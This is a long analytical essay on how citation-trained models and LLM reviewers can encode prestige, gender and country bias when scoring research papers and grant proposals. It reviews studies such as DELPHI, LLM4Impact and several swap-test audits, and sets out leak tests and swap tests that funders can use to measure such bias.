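The evidence on the effect of country is weaker, because no one can publish the same paper from two countries. Researchers compared how often countries cite one another with how similar their abstracts are, using nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012. If citations depended only on subject, they would match the similarity of the abstracts. The United States received far more citations than the similarity predicted, and most countries outside the leading research nations received fewer. The gap between the leading nations and the others grew over the period. Some of it may reflect merit, because papers with similar abstracts can differ a lot in quality.

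The gender gap in citations is small for individual papers. Andersen, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Gender variations in citation distributions in medicine are very small*, compared about 1.27 million papers and found that women's papers received 6.5% to 12.6% fewer citations on average. They attribute the difference to self-citation and journal prestige. *Survivors in science* (2025) reports no overall difference in field-adjusted citations in either the sciences or the social sciences. In the most recent five years, it reports a difference only in mathematics, where the men's average was 26% higher. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports that men's papers received 1.0% more citations than expected at conferences and 0.5% more in journals.

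*Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025), however, compared the most productive researchers, matching men with women who had similar publication records. The men generally had more citations, by an amount that varied between fields, but the closest matches for some of them were women with rather different records.

A small average gap can matter when a funder uses a strict cut-off. Suppose women's papers get 10% fewer citations at every citation level, with the same spread as in the two-journal example. At a cut-off that 5% of men's papers pass, only about 4% of women's would pass, which is a fifth fewer. The gap can be harmful even if it is traced to journal prestige, because if some journals judge women's papers more harshly, a comparison within journals will miss that bias.

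### Whether citations track replicability

Citations don't seem to reliably favour findings that hold up when someone repeats the study, which makes them a worse training target. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* describes an analysis of 80 replication studies by the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy. Papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap was larger in *Nature* and *Science*, but that comparison covers only 21 papers.

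Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14%, so most of the citations continued. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology.

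Systems biology, which builds computer models of living systems, is a counterexample. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models had 3.4 more citations on average than the others. But reproducing a computer model is a different test from repeating an experiment on people. Other researchers can also build on a working model directly, which may explain the extra citations.

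A funder that cares whether findings hold up therefore needs a different target. Replication results are a complicated one because they depend on how success is judged. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 methods of judging success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

### Predicting projects and careers

Sikimić and Radovanović (2022) built the target in *Machine learning in scientific grant review* from the results of 67 past Fermilab experiments. They gave each project an efficiency score, which was highest if no other project had produced more with the same number of researchers and teams over the same length of time. They measured output as the number of papers in each of six citation bands. The models predicted the score from the three resource figures, with an average error of 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sikimić and Radovanović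 warn that citations are unreliable and that applicants could tailor their proposals to the model. The target also contains a value judgement, since a very large experiment can look inefficient even if its one discovery was worth the cost.

When a funder scores the applicant, it also risks statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average. Suppose women in a field had worse access to mentors and equipment for decades, and so were cited less. A model trained on those careers will predict lower impact for women now, even if the obstacles are gone. Leaving gender out of the inputs may not help, because publication counts and citation records differ by gender and can act as proxies for it.

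One test of this used 111,156 computer scientists who had been publishing for 5 to 12 years. The models used each person's record up to 2005, but not their gender, to predict whether their h-index in 2010 would be in the top quarter. A researcher with an h-index of 5 has five papers with at least five citations each. The best model classified 91.0% of people correctly, and it correctly identified women who reached the top quarter almost as often as men who did.

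By that measure the model was fair, but it reproduced most of an existing gap. In the test data, 23.6% of the men and 20.8% of the women reached the top quarter, so the women were about 12% less likely to do so. The model put women in the top group 8.6% less often than men. It did not add a clear penalty of its own, and the women it picked were slightly less likely to succeed than the men it picked. Equal error rates cannot show whether the original 12% gap came from discrimination, because they are calculated by treating the h-index as the truth.

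The model did worse with people who had been publishing for only four to six years. It identified successful women 4.1% less often than successful men, and it put women in the top group 14.5% less often. Applicants to an early-career scheme would have publishing records about that short.

### Past reviewers' marks

Reviewers' marks are closer to what a funder wants, because the funder asked the reviewers about quality. But training on thousands of marks averages out only their random error, so the model keeps any preference that many reviewers share.

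For example, suppose reviewers on average give one of two equally good proposals half a point more because its author is famous. If each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, independent reviewers will mark the famous author's proposal higher about 64% of the time. A model that has learned the average mark, and whose inputs reveal the author's fame, will rank that proposal higher every time. The model would agree with the average reviewer better than another human would, but it would apply the bias more consistently.

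The Wolverhampton experiment for the REF is the main large test of this target. In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) used the assessors' confidential provisional scores for 84,966 articles. They merged scores of two stars or fewer into one class, because those articles earn no funding, and kept three and four stars as separate classes. They tried 32 algorithms, training on half the articles in each subject and testing on the rest. In the best subject, the model gave the same class as the assessors 72% of the time. Results were best in the medical and physical sciences and economics. In most other subjects, including engineering, mathematics and the humanities, the models improved much less on a simple baseline, and in some they hardly improved on it.

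The REF assessors did not work blind, so their scores could reflect the standing of the author, institution or journal. Thelwall and colleagues list many biases that earlier research has suggested affect such reviews, including bias by nationality and language and bias against challenging findings. They also warn that a model might learn which topics or methods the best groups use and predict scores from those, which would be "accurate but undesirable". The 72% figure does not measure how much of the agreement arose this way.

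REF policy is to destroy the scores of individual articles, so later research on LLMs mostly compares their scores with the average for the department that submitted the article. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) explains two drawbacks of this. Averages make real relationships look weaker, and the comparison can be misleading for a whole department if ChatGPT gives higher scores to the kind of research in which it specialises. The averages also hide any bias within a department. Even if the assessors underrated women's articles relative to those of their colleagues, every article from the department is assigned the same average, so the data cannot show whether ChatGPT treats women better or worse than the assessors did.

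In this newer work, the researchers give the LLM each paper's title and abstract and the REF criteria, without training it on REF scores, and average several answers. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), for example, averaged five answers for each model. Without REF scores to learn from, though, the LLM may respond to features that mattered less to the assessors. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) examined six subject areas in health and the life sciences and found that the complexity of an abstract's language correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the REF's. This held for both 500 papers with individual REF scores and 39,832 with departmental averages, so the averages seem good enough for this question.

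ChatGPT agrees with the experts much better about whole departments. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's scores for departments' research environments mostly correlated with the experts' scores at 0.65 to 0.80, although there was no significant relationship in Classics. These correlations are high, but an LLM that relied mainly on the university's reputation might do nearly as well, since reputation and expert scores are probably correlated.

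### What the remedies fix

Adjusting citations for field and year is easy and almost always worth doing. Thelwall and colleagues take ln(1 + citations) for each article and divide it by the average for the same field and year, so 1 is average. This stops a model from scoring biomedical papers above mathematics papers just because biomedical researchers cite more. It doesn't correct for the attention a paper gets within its field because of its journal, author or country.

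Adjusting for the journal as well is more controversial. In the two-journal example, it works perfectly if A's advantage comes entirely from attention, but if A's papers really are better, it takes labels away from papers that deserve them. Traag argues against it, partly because earlier research found that citations adjusted this way no longer correlated with expert evaluations. That argument is weaker if the experts were themselves influenced by the journal's name, which he accepts is possible. A developer could instead divide out only the estimated multiplier and keep the part due to selection. But this requires preprints, and the estimated multiplier ranges from 6.0 to 9.9, so the correction could be far off.

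A longer citation window gives papers that are slow to gather citations more time to do so, which matters especially for novel work. It also leaves more time for failed replications to reduce a paper's citations, and Clark and colleagues found that this decline grew over the years. However, a longer window can increase the journal's advantage. In Traag's formula, the ratio between two journals starts close to the ratio of their multipliers and then grows as citations compound. A ten-year window also means that the newest papers in the training data are ten years old, so the model learns from an older and possibly less equal system.

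Using several targets helps if their biases differ. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 215,928 pairs in which one item did better than the other on one of seven measures, including citations, awards, patents and media attention. Most usefully, both papers in a best-paper pair come from the same computer science conference, and both papers in a Nobel Prize pair are by the same scientist, so a model can't succeed on those pairs just by recognising a famous conference or laureate. The citation pairs are matched only by field and year, so differences in citations can still reflect the attention a paper gets because of its journal or authors.

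Some new measures may track fame even more closely than citations do. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) proposes measuring a paper's impact by how much information about it LLMs retain, partly because citations suffer from the Matthew effect. The researchers tested 17 LLMs on 549 computer science papers and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their measure and citations. Questions about who wrote the paper were the most informative, which suggests that the new measure would also suffer from the Matthew effect.

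Marks from experts who cannot see the author, institution or journal address prestige bias most directly. They cost much more to collect than citations. It is better to collect them before publication, because experts may recognise a published paper. Hiding these details does not remove any preference the experts share for familiar topics, certain methods or fluent English. Work that is better because the lab had more money will also get higher marks, which is fair when judging a paper but less useful for deciding where new money would do the most good.

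A funder that cannot afford blind marks for all its training data can use a smaller set to check a citation target. In the two-journal example, experts could blind-mark 400 papers from each journal, with one mark per paper. If A's papers had twice the merit, their marks should average about a third of a standard deviation higher than B's, even if the experts agreed as weakly as UKRI's reviewers did. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to distinguish real merit from extra readers. For training, too, one blind mark on each of many papers is usually better value than many marks on a few, because the random error averages out across papers.

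## Choosing what the model is shown about a paper

A developer who has to train a model to predict citations can still limit prestige bias by choosing the model's inputs. The usual inputs are a paper's text, references and journal, its authors' institutions and past records, and, if the paper is already published, its early citations. Each input can make predictions more accurate, but some of the gain may come from better predictions of attention rather than merit.

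### DELPHI

Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, combined nearly all of these inputs except the text. They built their system, DELPHI (Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help funders spot important biotechnology papers early.

DELPHI starts from a graph, a network whose points are papers, authors, institutions and journals and whose lines are links such as citations and authorship. The graph covers 42 life-science journals from 1980 to 2019 and has over 7.8 million points. For each paper, the program calculates 29 features, including authorship, journal, citations and research networks, according to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021). It tracks these features over time, so it can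 measure how fast a paper's influence is spreading. Some features go beyond the papers that cite a given paper to include the papers that cite those.

DELPHI learns which patterns of features went with high-impact papers in the past, then estimates the probability that a new paper will be in the top 5% by "time-rescaled centrality" five years after publication. This measure is a version of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, in which a citation counts for more if the citing paper is itself well cited. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Weis and Jacobson rescaled the values to make different years comparable. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reports that the top 5% held 35% of the total impact in the graph.

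In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies. A model that flagged every paper would have found all 20, so the false positives are more informative than this count. Times Higher Education reports that choosing papers by their citations after two years gave about 40% false positives, and that DELPHI halved that rate. DELPHI also found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would have missed.

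Weis and Jacobson argued that using many features would reduce bias, since funders would no longer depend on a few simple measures that often reflect reputation. If a paper by a little-known research group starts to spread outside its own field, DELPHI can detect this while the citation count is still low. In their reply to critics on MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* page, they add that some mid-ranked journals in their data had a higher average predicted impact than some top-ranked ones. They also proposed that funders back several promising, largely unconnected groups of papers. Their example is Alzheimer's research, where for some 20 years it was very hard to get a grant for anything but the dominant amyloid hypothesis. However, each group of papers would still need a high predicted impact, so an approach that few people had cited might not qualify.

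Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* quotes several critics of DELPHI. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected that it still defined impact mostly by citations, so it would optimise "scientific self-reference". Andreas Bender, who directs an innovation campus in Berlin, expected it to carry existing academic biases into the future. Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo said she would never want such software to analyse her "clearly Hispanic-sounding female name" for a funding decision. The 29 features mainly describe citations and authors' networks, so the name itself may not have mattered much. But if people with such names have been cited less in the past, those features can still disadvantage them.

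Adding features does not in itself make a model rely less on reputation, since the model still uses an author's standing wherever that improves its predictions. How much the added features help depends on the paper's age. In a footnote to their reply, Weis and Jacobson say that the citation graph dominates once a paper has several citations, but that before any citations "only reputational features" exist, such as author, network and journal. Their argument therefore works fairly well for a paper that has been out for a year or two, but badly for the new papers that editors have to judge.

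DELPHI's published picks were also fairly visible already. Its data came from 42 journals, including *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and *The Lancet*, and left out work that appeared only in obscure journals. The paper's supplement lists a sample of 53 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would do well. Four journals (*Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and *Nature Biotechnology*) published 34 of them, and all 53 already had at least 24 citations by 2019. A funder would probably have heard of most of these papers without DELPHI. The list doesn't prove that DELPHI favoured those four journals, since they may have published the best work.

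### Text and references

Later systems make it easier to see what each input contributes. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) uses only a paper's title, abstract and publication date, whereas DELPHI did not use the papers' text. An existing language model turns each title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A smaller network then uses these numbers and the date to predict the paper's citations after one to five years.

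For papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in early 2021, MIRAI's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations five years later. The correlation was 0.47 for PageRank, probably because PageRank also depends on who will cite the citing papers, which is hard to guess from an abstract. Training on citations helped a lot. On papers from early 2024, MIRAI's correlation for two-year citations was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose LLM given only a prompt.

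So text alone can predict citations quite well, but not all of that accuracy reflects the papers' quality. Li and Jacobson did not adjust citation counts for field, so a model can do fairly well just by recognising the field. Text also reflects other advantages, such as a fashionable topic, fluent English or an experiment that only a rich laboratory could afford.

Much of the useful information in an abstract is about results. Jie, Chu and Wang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation*, trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict whether the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences had accepted a paper. It was right 68.3% of the time when given the abstract and 61.3% when given a three-sentence summary of the idea that left out the results. The precision and recall figures for these models imply that the conferences had accepted about 42% of the test papers,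 so always answering "reject" would have been right about 58% of the time. A proposal is more like the summary than the abstract, which is one more reason not to expect a model that works on papers to work on proposals.

References show which earlier work a paper builds on and how close it is to a busy area of research. Vital, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG*, tested how much this information improves predictions based on a paper's text. They used 35,354 papers from one materials science journal and tried to predict which would be among the most cited for their year. A model that combined the abstracts with the citation links between the papers reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen top paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other paper, so 0.5 is chance. OpenAI LLMs given only the paper itself reached up to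 0.87, and adding information about its neighbours in the citation graph often made no difference or made the predictions worse.

That suggests references add little for a model that reads the text well. However, the papers date from 2009 to 2020, so the LLMs may already have known how the papers were received. A reference list can also reveal who wrote a paper, because researchers tend to cite themselves, and it can be manipulated, because adding a few famous references is much easier than getting better results.

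### Journal, institution and authors

Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Impact*, give a language model nearly everything known about a paper on the day it appears. They took 2 million papers from 2005 to 2020 and built a graph around each one of its references, authors, journal or conference, and institutions. To prevent hindsight, they counted only citations from before the paper came out. The system condenses this graph into ten sets of numbers and places them before the title and abstract, where the language model processes them like extra words. It then sets how much weight to give the text and the graph for each paper, and adjusts the result for the field and date.

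When the team retrained the system without the graph, its average error rose by 6.6% on papers from the same years as the training data and by 4.2% on later papers. Removing the part where the language model reads the text raised the error by almost 13% on both sets of papers. The table shows the graph results as the factor by which a typical prediction is off, alongside Jie and colleagues' acceptance results.

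| Test | Measure | Without identity inputs | With identity inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jie and colleagues: idea | Correct predictions | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Jie and colleagues: idea and "capability" | Correct predictions | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Cao and colleagues: same years as training | Typical error | factor of 2.13 | factor of 2.03 |
| Cao and colleagues: later years | Typical error | factor of 2.27 | factor of 2.19 |

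These gains are small. For LLM4Impact, they are only rough upper limits on what the journal, authors and institutions added by themselves, because the graph that the team removed also contained the references.

An input can strongly influence individual scores even if it adds little accuracy. Cao and colleagues also changed one cue at a time on 20 computer science papers. Changing the journal or conference moved the predicted citations most in every model they tried. Changing the authors had a much smaller effect. When they replaced the abstract with a generic template, the larger version of LLM4Impact predicted about 58 fewer citations after five years, while shuffling the sentences hardly changed its prediction.

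This test does not show that a developer can safely leave authors' names in the model's input. It covered only twenty papers from one field. Famous authors also publish in famous journals, so their names add less information when the model is given the journal too. If the developer removed the journal, the model might give the names more weight, and someone would have to repeat the test. There is hardly any evidence about institutions, because the data had a usable institution for only 7.7% of the papers (and a journal or conference for 46.1%). A model cannot learn much from an input that is nearly always missing, but it might learn a lot from institutions in a university's or funder's more complete records.

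Jie and colleagues gave their model the authors' names, gender, country, institution and position in the author list. With this information alone, the model predicted acceptance correctly 59.3% of the time, barely better than always answering "reject". Adding it to the idea raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance with a test set of about 1,700 papers. But a separate analysis of reviewers' average ratings found that author information helped somewhat even when the idea was known. Both conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. At a journal that shows the names, author information would probably improve accuracy more, partly because the model would imitate the reviewers' prestige bias.

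The "capability" input did better, at 64.2% by itself, but despite its name it is mostly an assessment of the finished paper. The researchers had an LLM read the paper, rate its authors' mathematics, experimental design and writing, and estimate the computing power and money they had used. Someone choosing between ideas has no finished paper yet, so the team also trained a model to infer capability from the author information and the idea. Accuracy then fell from 64.6% to 62.3%, about one point better than BERT achieved with the idea alone.

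### Early citations

Early citations are probably the strongest input, as Weis and Jacobson's footnote suggests, but they arrive too late for an editor or anyone judging a proposal. They are useful for evaluating papers already published, for example to find ones that deserve more funding.

Results that rely on early citations can look better than they are. A paper's five-year citation count includes citations from its first two years, so a model given the two-year count already has part of the number it is meant to predict. Vital and colleagues mention warnings about this in earlier research. A fairer test would have the model predict only the citations that arrive after the scoring date. Early citations also reflect any attention the journal and the authors have already brought to the paper.

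### When a track record is evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a model should see who wrote a paper. Jie and colleagues argue that it should, because a good idea sets an upper limit on what a paper can achieve and the team's ability determines how rigorous the work turns out to be. This argument could also apply to finished papers. Reviewers rarely repeat an experiment or inspect all the raw data, so a team's history of careful work is some evidence that the parts reviewers cannot see are sound.

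However, a finished paper contains most of the evidence needed to judge it. A proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it. If reviewers cannot see something important, such as the data or the code, a journal can ask for it, and the answer will be better evidence than the author's reputation. A track record also consists partly of past attention, so a model that uses it credits people again for advantages they have already had, and an unknown author cannot make up for this in the paper itself.

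For finished papers, I would expect few editors to lose much by hiding identities, given how little accuracy the inputs add.

 The small gains in the table point the same way, although better data on institutions could change that.

The ability to deliver is a legitimate criterion for proposals, so it matters whether a team has run a clinical trial of this size before or has access to the telescope it needs. This is a reason to show reviewers specific evidence of ability, but a weak reason to give a model the applicant's h-index or the university's name. Weis himself warned, in MIT News, against models that learn to predict impact solely from measures such as the h-index, author citation counts and affiliation. Jie and colleagues also advise caution with such models in funding decisions, because they could worsen existing inequalities.

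A funder can score an idea with the applicants' identities hidden, then have human reviewers judge separately whether the team can carry it out. This uses the relevant evidence without letting a famous name raise the score of a weak idea. For an early-career applicant, the reviewers would compare the team's skills and equipment with what the project requires, not a short publication record with a long one.

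### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting the author line leaves many clues to who wrote the paper. A phrase such as "in our earlier work", followed by a reference, identifies the authors directly. The reference list may cite one group unusually often, the topic may require equipment that only a few laboratories own, and the style of English may suggest the authors' country. Human reviewers can use these clues too, and often recognise senior authors.

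LLMs may also have seen the paper before. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Prestige over merit* while preparing an audit of how author identity affects an LLM's reviews. GPT-4o-mini, a small model with no internet access, correctly identified who wrote six of ten papers published in early 2025 in *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. The published versions came out after the model's training data ended, but preprints, working papers and media coverage had circulated earlier. The team then altered the titles and abstracts and checked that the model could no longer identify the authors.

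With only ten papers, the true rate for such articles could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. The uneven pattern is more worrying than the exact rate, because the problem was worst for papers that had already received media attention. Blinding may therefore fail most often for the people whose prestige would help them most.

Removing institution names from papers can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose half the papers in a field come from prestigious institutions, whose names double a paper's citations regardless of its merit. The developer removes the names, but the model can still infer the type of institution from the topic and references, and is right 80% of the time. Assume these clues are unrelated to merit. On the log scale, the model adds 0.8 × ln 2 to its prediction for a paper that looks prestigious and 0.2 × ln 2 for one that does not. The difference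 is 0.42, so if two papers are equally good, the one that looks prestigious gets a prediction about 52% higher.

The average gap shrinks because some papers look more or less prestigious than they are. Papers from prestigious institutions would keep about 28% of the advantage they would have if the model saw the names. Blinding greatly reduces the bias in this case but does not remove it, and it creates a new bias against papers from prestigious institutions that happen to look ordinary.

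### Checking a blinded input for leaks

An organisation can measure leakage by trying to predict the institution from the blinded input:

1. Collect past papers and prepare them exactly as the scoring model would receive them. Label each as coming from a prestigious institution or not, and match the two groups by field and year, so that these differences alone cannot give the answer away.
2. Train a separate model to predict the label, and test it on papers by authors who do not appear in its training data. Then repeat the test with the same authors allowed in both sets, to see whether the model also recognises individuals.
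3. Compare its accuracy with chance. With 400 test papers, half from each group, chance is 50% and the standard error is 2.5 points, so anything above about 55% is a warning.
4. If an LLM will do the scoring, ask it to name the authors, and then to pick the right institution from a list of five. Chance is 20% on the list, which may reveal knowledge too vague for the LLM to produce a name.
5. Remove one part of the input at a time, such as the references or the acknowledgements, and repeat the test to find where the leak is.

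Success above chance does not prove bias, because the model may be detecting quality if prestigious institutions produce better papers on average. A further check is to take papers that experts marked equally without seeing the authors' names, and test whether the scoring model gives higher scores to those the leak test classed as prestigious. If it does, it is probably using the leak. A result at chance does not rule out a leak either, since a more capable model might detect clues that this one missed.

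Some leaks of the authors' identity are easy to prevent. Deleting acknowledgements and obvious self-references has almost no downside, and an LLM cannot have memorised a manuscript if it scores it before the preprint appears. Topic and method are harder to remove, because they reveal the laboratory but also contain much of what a reviewer needs to judge. If the organisation trains its own model, it may be better to leave them in and train on marks from experts who were not shown the authors' names, instead of on citations. As long as the experts did not guess who the authors were, information about identity would then do little to help the model predict the marks.

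## Testing whether a name or an institution changes the score

A swap test directly measures whether an author's name, institution or record changes a paper's score. It changes only that detail, so any consistent difference in the score must come from that change. A leak test shows whether a model can infer where a paper comes from, but not whether this changes the score.

The idea comes from hiring studies, in which researchers send employers similar CVs under different names. The researchers can't send one employer the same CV 50 times, so they need many CVs, which may differ in quality. An LLM keeps no memory between separate requests, so a tester can submit the same paper as often as necessary.

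A funder needs the test most if its model receives the applicants' identities. If the input is blinded, the tester can still swap any remaining clues, such as references to the authors' earlier work.

### How to run a swap test

A funder that wants to know whether its model favours prestigious universities could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 200 past papers or proposals that scored close to the cut-off, some above it and some below. They should be unpublished or newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't recognise the real authors.
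2. Make versions of each text that differ only in the university. Keep the author's name and country the same, and use several universities at each level of prestige, so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.
3. Add a control swap between two equally prestigious universities, to see how much the scores move when prestige stays the same.
4. Score every version several times, in separate requests, with the model, prompt and output format that the funder really uses.
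5. For each paper, subtract the average score of the less prestigious version from that of the more prestigious one. Then average these differences over all the papers, and base the margin of error on the number of papers, not the number of runs.
6. Apply the real cut-off to both versions and count how many decisions flip in each direction.
7. Correct for the number of comparisons if the test covers several attributes.

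Suppose 12 of the 200 papers pass only with the prestigious university and three pass only with the other one. If prestige made no difference, 15 flips would split at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of bias if prestige was the only thing tested. If the funder also tested gender, seniority and country, the simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by four, to 1.25%, and the result would not be significant.

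The direction of a model's bias can depend on the output format, so the test needs to use the real one. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested how 14 LLMs allocate resources between people. When the models rated claimants one at a time, they favoured ethnic minorities, but when they ranked claimants side by side, they penalised some of the same groups. A funder that ranks proposals against each other therefore can't rely on a test that scored them separately.

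### Prestige in ten papers

Howell and colleagues ran the largest swap test by number of responses. They disguised ten *PNAS* papers so that GPT-4o-mini could no longer name the authors, then attached 40 invented names and four real universities to each paper. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model acted as a journal editor, giving a score from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject the paper without review. It also acted as a specialist reviewer, giving a score, comments and a recommendation. Fifty repeats of each combination, plus a small blinded control group, produced 402,500 responses.

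According to the August 2026 revision of the paper, an affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The average scores were 82 and 72, so both effects were smaller than one point. The editor's penalty remained statistically significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after correction for multiple comparisons.

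The effect on decisions is much less certain. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, with a p-value of 0.045, which would not be significant after correcting for even two comparisons. The revision presents this result more cautiously than the 2025 version did, and treats the lower quality scores as the main finding.

Howell and colleagues also ran 20 tests of whether prestige changes the effect of gender or race. If none of these effects existed, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about 64% of the time. They therefore used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 20, the next with 0.05 divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

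In the one pattern that survived, women did worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, in both the reviewer's scores and its recommendations. Women's rejection rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than men's at the less prestigious universities and 1.0 points lower at the prestigious ones. The 1.6-point difference between these two gaps is statistically significant, but neither gap is significant on its own. So the study doesn't clearly show that women at less prestigious universities fare worse than the men there.

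Repeating the test thousands of times gives a precise answer for these ten papers but little evidence about others. All ten had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to persist, and perhaps grow, for unpublished or borderline work. That seems plausible, but they tested only one small model from 2024.

Their blinded control group also shows why a tester should compare prestigious universities with less prestigious ones rather than with no author listed. The model recommended rejecting 8.2% of the blinded versions, a higher rate than for either kind of university, so adding any author seems to have helped. But the team collected only 500 blinded responses to that question, so chance could have moved this rate by a percentage point or two.

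### More papers and more kinds of author

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, used far more papers and models. They had nine LLMs rate 252 submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference, half of them accepted. Each model rated each paper from 1 to 10 under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine tended to favour the highly ranked universities, but by very different amounts. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating under the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 7.4%, with ties in the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

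Country could explain part of this difference. The lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, the highly ranked group had none from those countries, and the researchers changed the author's name to suit the country. Comparisons within the United States avoid this problem because they use the same American names. GPT-4o Mini rated 51 papers higher when they were attributed to MIT rather than Savannah State University, and 13 papers lower. This suggests that prestige affects ratings separately from country.

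Swapping MIT with the Technical University of Munich, another prestigious university, works as a control. GPT-4o Mini rated 30 papers higher under MIT and 29 higher under Munich, so the swap changed many ratings, but almost evenly in both directions. A tester should therefore measure how uneven the changes are as well as count them.

The author's record often had a larger effect than the university. When a paper's author had 100 publications in top venues instead of none, the nine models raised their ratings for 6% to 52% of papers, depending on the model and the group of papers, and lowered them for at most 11%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also rated 40% to 48% of papers higher when the author was a senior principal investigator rather than an undergraduate, and rated only 2% to 6% of papers lower.

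A funder that wants applicants' experience to affect proposal scores should decide before the test which score changes it would accept and how large they can be.

The results on gender are less consistent. Some of the nine models favoured male names and others female names, and the direction sometimes depended on the university. In the *PNAS* test, a female name lowered the editor's score by only 0.2% on average. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) varied the author's gender, institution and prominence on 330 economics papers. Three of the four models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3, gave higher ratings to papers attributed to top male authors and elite institutions than to the same papers with no author named. Some of the increase may come from naming any author at all.

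### Hard and soft ratings

A test that looks only at the rating an LLM outputs can miss a small bias. Before the LLM outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The hard rating is the one it outputs, here the most probable. The soft rating is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a model gives a paper from a little-known university a 6 with probability 0.60 and a 7 with probability 0.40. Changing the university to a famous one shifts the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. The soft rating rises from 6.40 to 6.45, but the hard rating is 6 in both cases and does not show the change.

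Macharla Vasu and colleagues found this pattern most clearly in Ministral 8B, a small open-weight model. On accepted papers, its hard ratings were tied in 94.2% of comparisons between highly ranked and lower-ranked universities. Its soft ratings were tied in only 4.8%; they were higher for the highly ranked university in 68.6% and for the lower-ranked one in 26.6%.

They suggest that safety training may mask a model's preferences without removing them. This may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the result, because a hard rating hides any shift too small to change which rating is most probable. The 68.6% shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is large, since a soft rating of 6.45 beats one of 6.44. To measure its size, a tester should report the average difference between the soft ratings.

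Whether such a small preference matters depends on how the organisation calculates its scores. If it uses one hard rating per paper, most of the bias disappears because the papers tie. Averaging many randomly sampled ratings instead gives a score close to the soft rating. This reduces random error, as in the UKRI trial, but it also lets a small bias decide the order of papers that would otherwise tie.

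Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, and the study has no soft ratings for its two commercial models. A tester can estimate soft ratings by sampling repeatedly. Detecting the difference between 6.40 and 6.45 for a single paper would take nearly 800 runs of each version. If the shift is similar across papers, ten runs of each version on 200 papers are enough to detect it.

### When a test finds nothing

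Some audits report no prestige bias, but a test can detect bias only if the model's scores can vary. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two open-weight models 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Qwen2.5-VL's average score was 7.43 with no author listed, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an invented, modest-sounding one. Pixtral-Large's averages were just as close.

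However, the models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models saw only the text, their averages for all groups of papers were between 7.0 and 7.2. The difference of 0.05 or 0.06 points between prestigious and modest affiliations is about a quarter of that range. So the result is weak evidence that a model able to tell good papers from bad would ignore prestige.

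Shen, Wang and colleagues also found no significant effect of affiliation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*. They asked five open-weight models to guess which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 published papers came from. The models were right only 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and mostly chose the two middle quarters. The results for two models came close to statistical significance (p = 0.054 and 0.08), but those models' answers didn't clearly favour the prestigious affiliation.

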